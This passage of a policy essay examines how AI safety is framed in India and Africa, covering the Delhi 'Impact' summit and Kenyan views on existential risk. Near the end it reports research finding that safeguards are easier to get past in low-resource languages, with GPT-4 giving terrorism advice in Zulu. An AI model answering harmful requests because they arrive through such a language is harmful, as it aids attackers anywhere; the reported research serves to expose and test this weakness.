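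The African network is small, as its Western counterpart once was. Chinasa Okolo, a Nigerian-American researcher, wrote the 2025 recommendations with Abungu, praised the Cape Town hub at its launch, and spoke at ILINA's session in Delhi. Jonathan Shock, the director of Cape Town's AI initiative, also spoke at that session. So researchers with public money and researchers with effective altruist money already work together, and an official would find it hard to deal with one group while avoiding the other.

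### From safety to impact

Many people in these regions think that existential risk is a priority for rich countries. The clearest example is the AI summit that India hosted in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026. Britain hosted the first summit in the series at Bletchley Park in 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. The 2024 Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its title, Paris held an "Action" summit in 2025, and India chose "Impact". Sangeeta Mahapatra, quoted in GIGA's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), sees the titles as a sign that governments and companies had changed their priorities.

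Indian commentators welcomed the change. Pant (2026), in *The AI Impact Summit 2026*, wrote that Delhi wanted to move the discussion from "abstract anxieties" about safety and competition to the question of who benefits, who is left out and who sets the rules. Kumar (2026), in *Beyond ‘Safety’*, similarly presented "safety" as cautionary and "impact" as desirable. CIOL's *India’s AI Impact Summit stands apart with its focus on impact* faulted the Bletchley summit for saying little about economies where access, cost and public services are more pressing than existential risk. Policy Circle's *AI Impact Summit 2026 puts deployment ahead of slogans* argued that AI will matter politically only if it reaches beyond English-speaking city dwellers.

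None of these reasons depends on a view of effective altruism. Gebru did name the movement when she accused it in 2022 of distorting AI research, but a minister who wants an AI system to advise farmers in Hindi can find Bletchley's agenda too narrow without having heard of effective altruism. India's summit also took place seven months before the Pentagon posted its slogan and news agencies explained it, so the campaign in Washington did not cause India's move away from the word "safety".

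Dropping the word "safety" from the summit's name was not simply a revolt of poor countries against rich ones, because South Korea and France had done it before India. India, Japan, Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had also all signed the Bletchley declaration, so their governments had accepted its warning of catastrophic harm. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that the United States endorsed the Delhi declaration while urging other countries to buy American chips, cloud services and models. The agenda of wider AI use therefore suited American companies as well as Indian villagers.

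Other critics thought the summit had done too little about present dangers. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's complaint that the summit produced no firm commitments on predictive policing, biometric surveillance or automated welfare decisions. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, describe criticism that companies had captured the event and that organisers had kept civil society groups out. Mahapatra said the summit had not addressed job losses or the demand for electricity. These critics want more regulation of AI, and would have little reason to be pleased if governments stopped talking about safety.

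India's government was probably also responding to a hopeful public. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Effective altruism can hardly explain this difference, since in early 2025 only 1–2% of adults even in the United States could say what it was. People in fast-growing economies may expect more from new technology, though a comparison between countries can't prove that. An AI safety group in São Paulo or Delhi may therefore find it harder to interest people in AI's dangers, even if nobody there holds effective altruism against it.

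### What existential risk means in Nairobi

Thigo put the objection most bluntly, at the session ILINA had helped to organise. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), he said of existential risk, "the chances of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa, come on". He wanted Africans to redefine the term, and he saw the real threats as those to democracy and social harmony. He put the chance of the rogue-AI scenarios at nil but thought a few scientists should keep studying them.

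He also objected to Africa's dependence on foreign companies, which he said take African data, keep most of the value abroad, and build systems without African knowledge or culture. He said Kenya was ChatGPT's biggest user and that its most common use there was emotional advice, so people were confiding in a model that didn't understand their circumstances. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* likewise lists technological dependence, harmful data extraction and exploitative working conditions among the continent's main risks, and notes that Africa has only 2 percent of the world's data centres.

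Shock agreed with much of this and said people were already using AI to spread disinformation around elections, often against women in politics. But he thought it was extremely important to study how AI might get out of control. Digital Watch's summary of the session reports a consensus among the panellists on redefining existential risk for Africa and doesn't mention effective altruism.

Abungu and his co-authors had given the usual reply the year before. They wrote that advanced AI could devastate Africa, or even cause human extinction, before Africans saw its promised benefits, and that the harm was likely to be worse there because governments had less capacity to respond. Thigo's nuclear button is a poor test of whether Africa is at risk. No African state has nuclear weapons, but a nuclear war elsewhere could ruin harvests in Africa, and an engineered pandemic would cross its borders.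 Thigo also gave his estimate of nil five months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

The fact that a catastrophe would harm everyone doesn't show that Kenya should spend money on preventing one. A one-in-a-million cut in the chance of extinction would save 8,000 people on average, including nearly 60 Kenyans and about 1,450 Indians. If Kenya alone paid for that cut, it would get less than 1 percent of the benefit. If governments count only their own citizens, Kenya's therefore has much less reason to act than India's, and a small rich country such as Norway is in the same position as Kenya. The sensible answer is an agreement in which many countries share the cost, which requires their governments to take part in the negotiations.

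Kenya and Japan were both founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, so Wiaterek and colleagues are not quite right to complain that Africa has been absent from it. But membership is worth less to Kenya because, unlike Japan, it had no government institute with staff who could test models. Thigo said that most African governments have strategies for AI but no policies, and that many of his colleagues in the public sector think AI is ChatGPT.

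In a 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues raise a different worry about the objection. They recall that many developing countries came to see cuts in carbon emissions as a threat to economic growth, which made a climate agreement harder to reach. They ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. The Delhi summit came fairly close to that position. India could want better crop advice without wanting superintelligence, since an existing model may be good enough for farmers. But diplomats might not distinguish between the two when someone proposes a limit on training.

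Some work would help with both kinds of risk. Wiaterek and colleagues report that users can get past a model's safeguards more easily in languages with little training data, and that GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when asked in Zulu. This weakness gives Zulu speakers a worse product, and a terrorist anywhere can exploit it with a translation program. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) describes a proposal for tests in more than 25 African languages and early-warning systems for harm. A government could pay for those tests to give its citizens AI that works, and would also learn something about catastrophic misuse.
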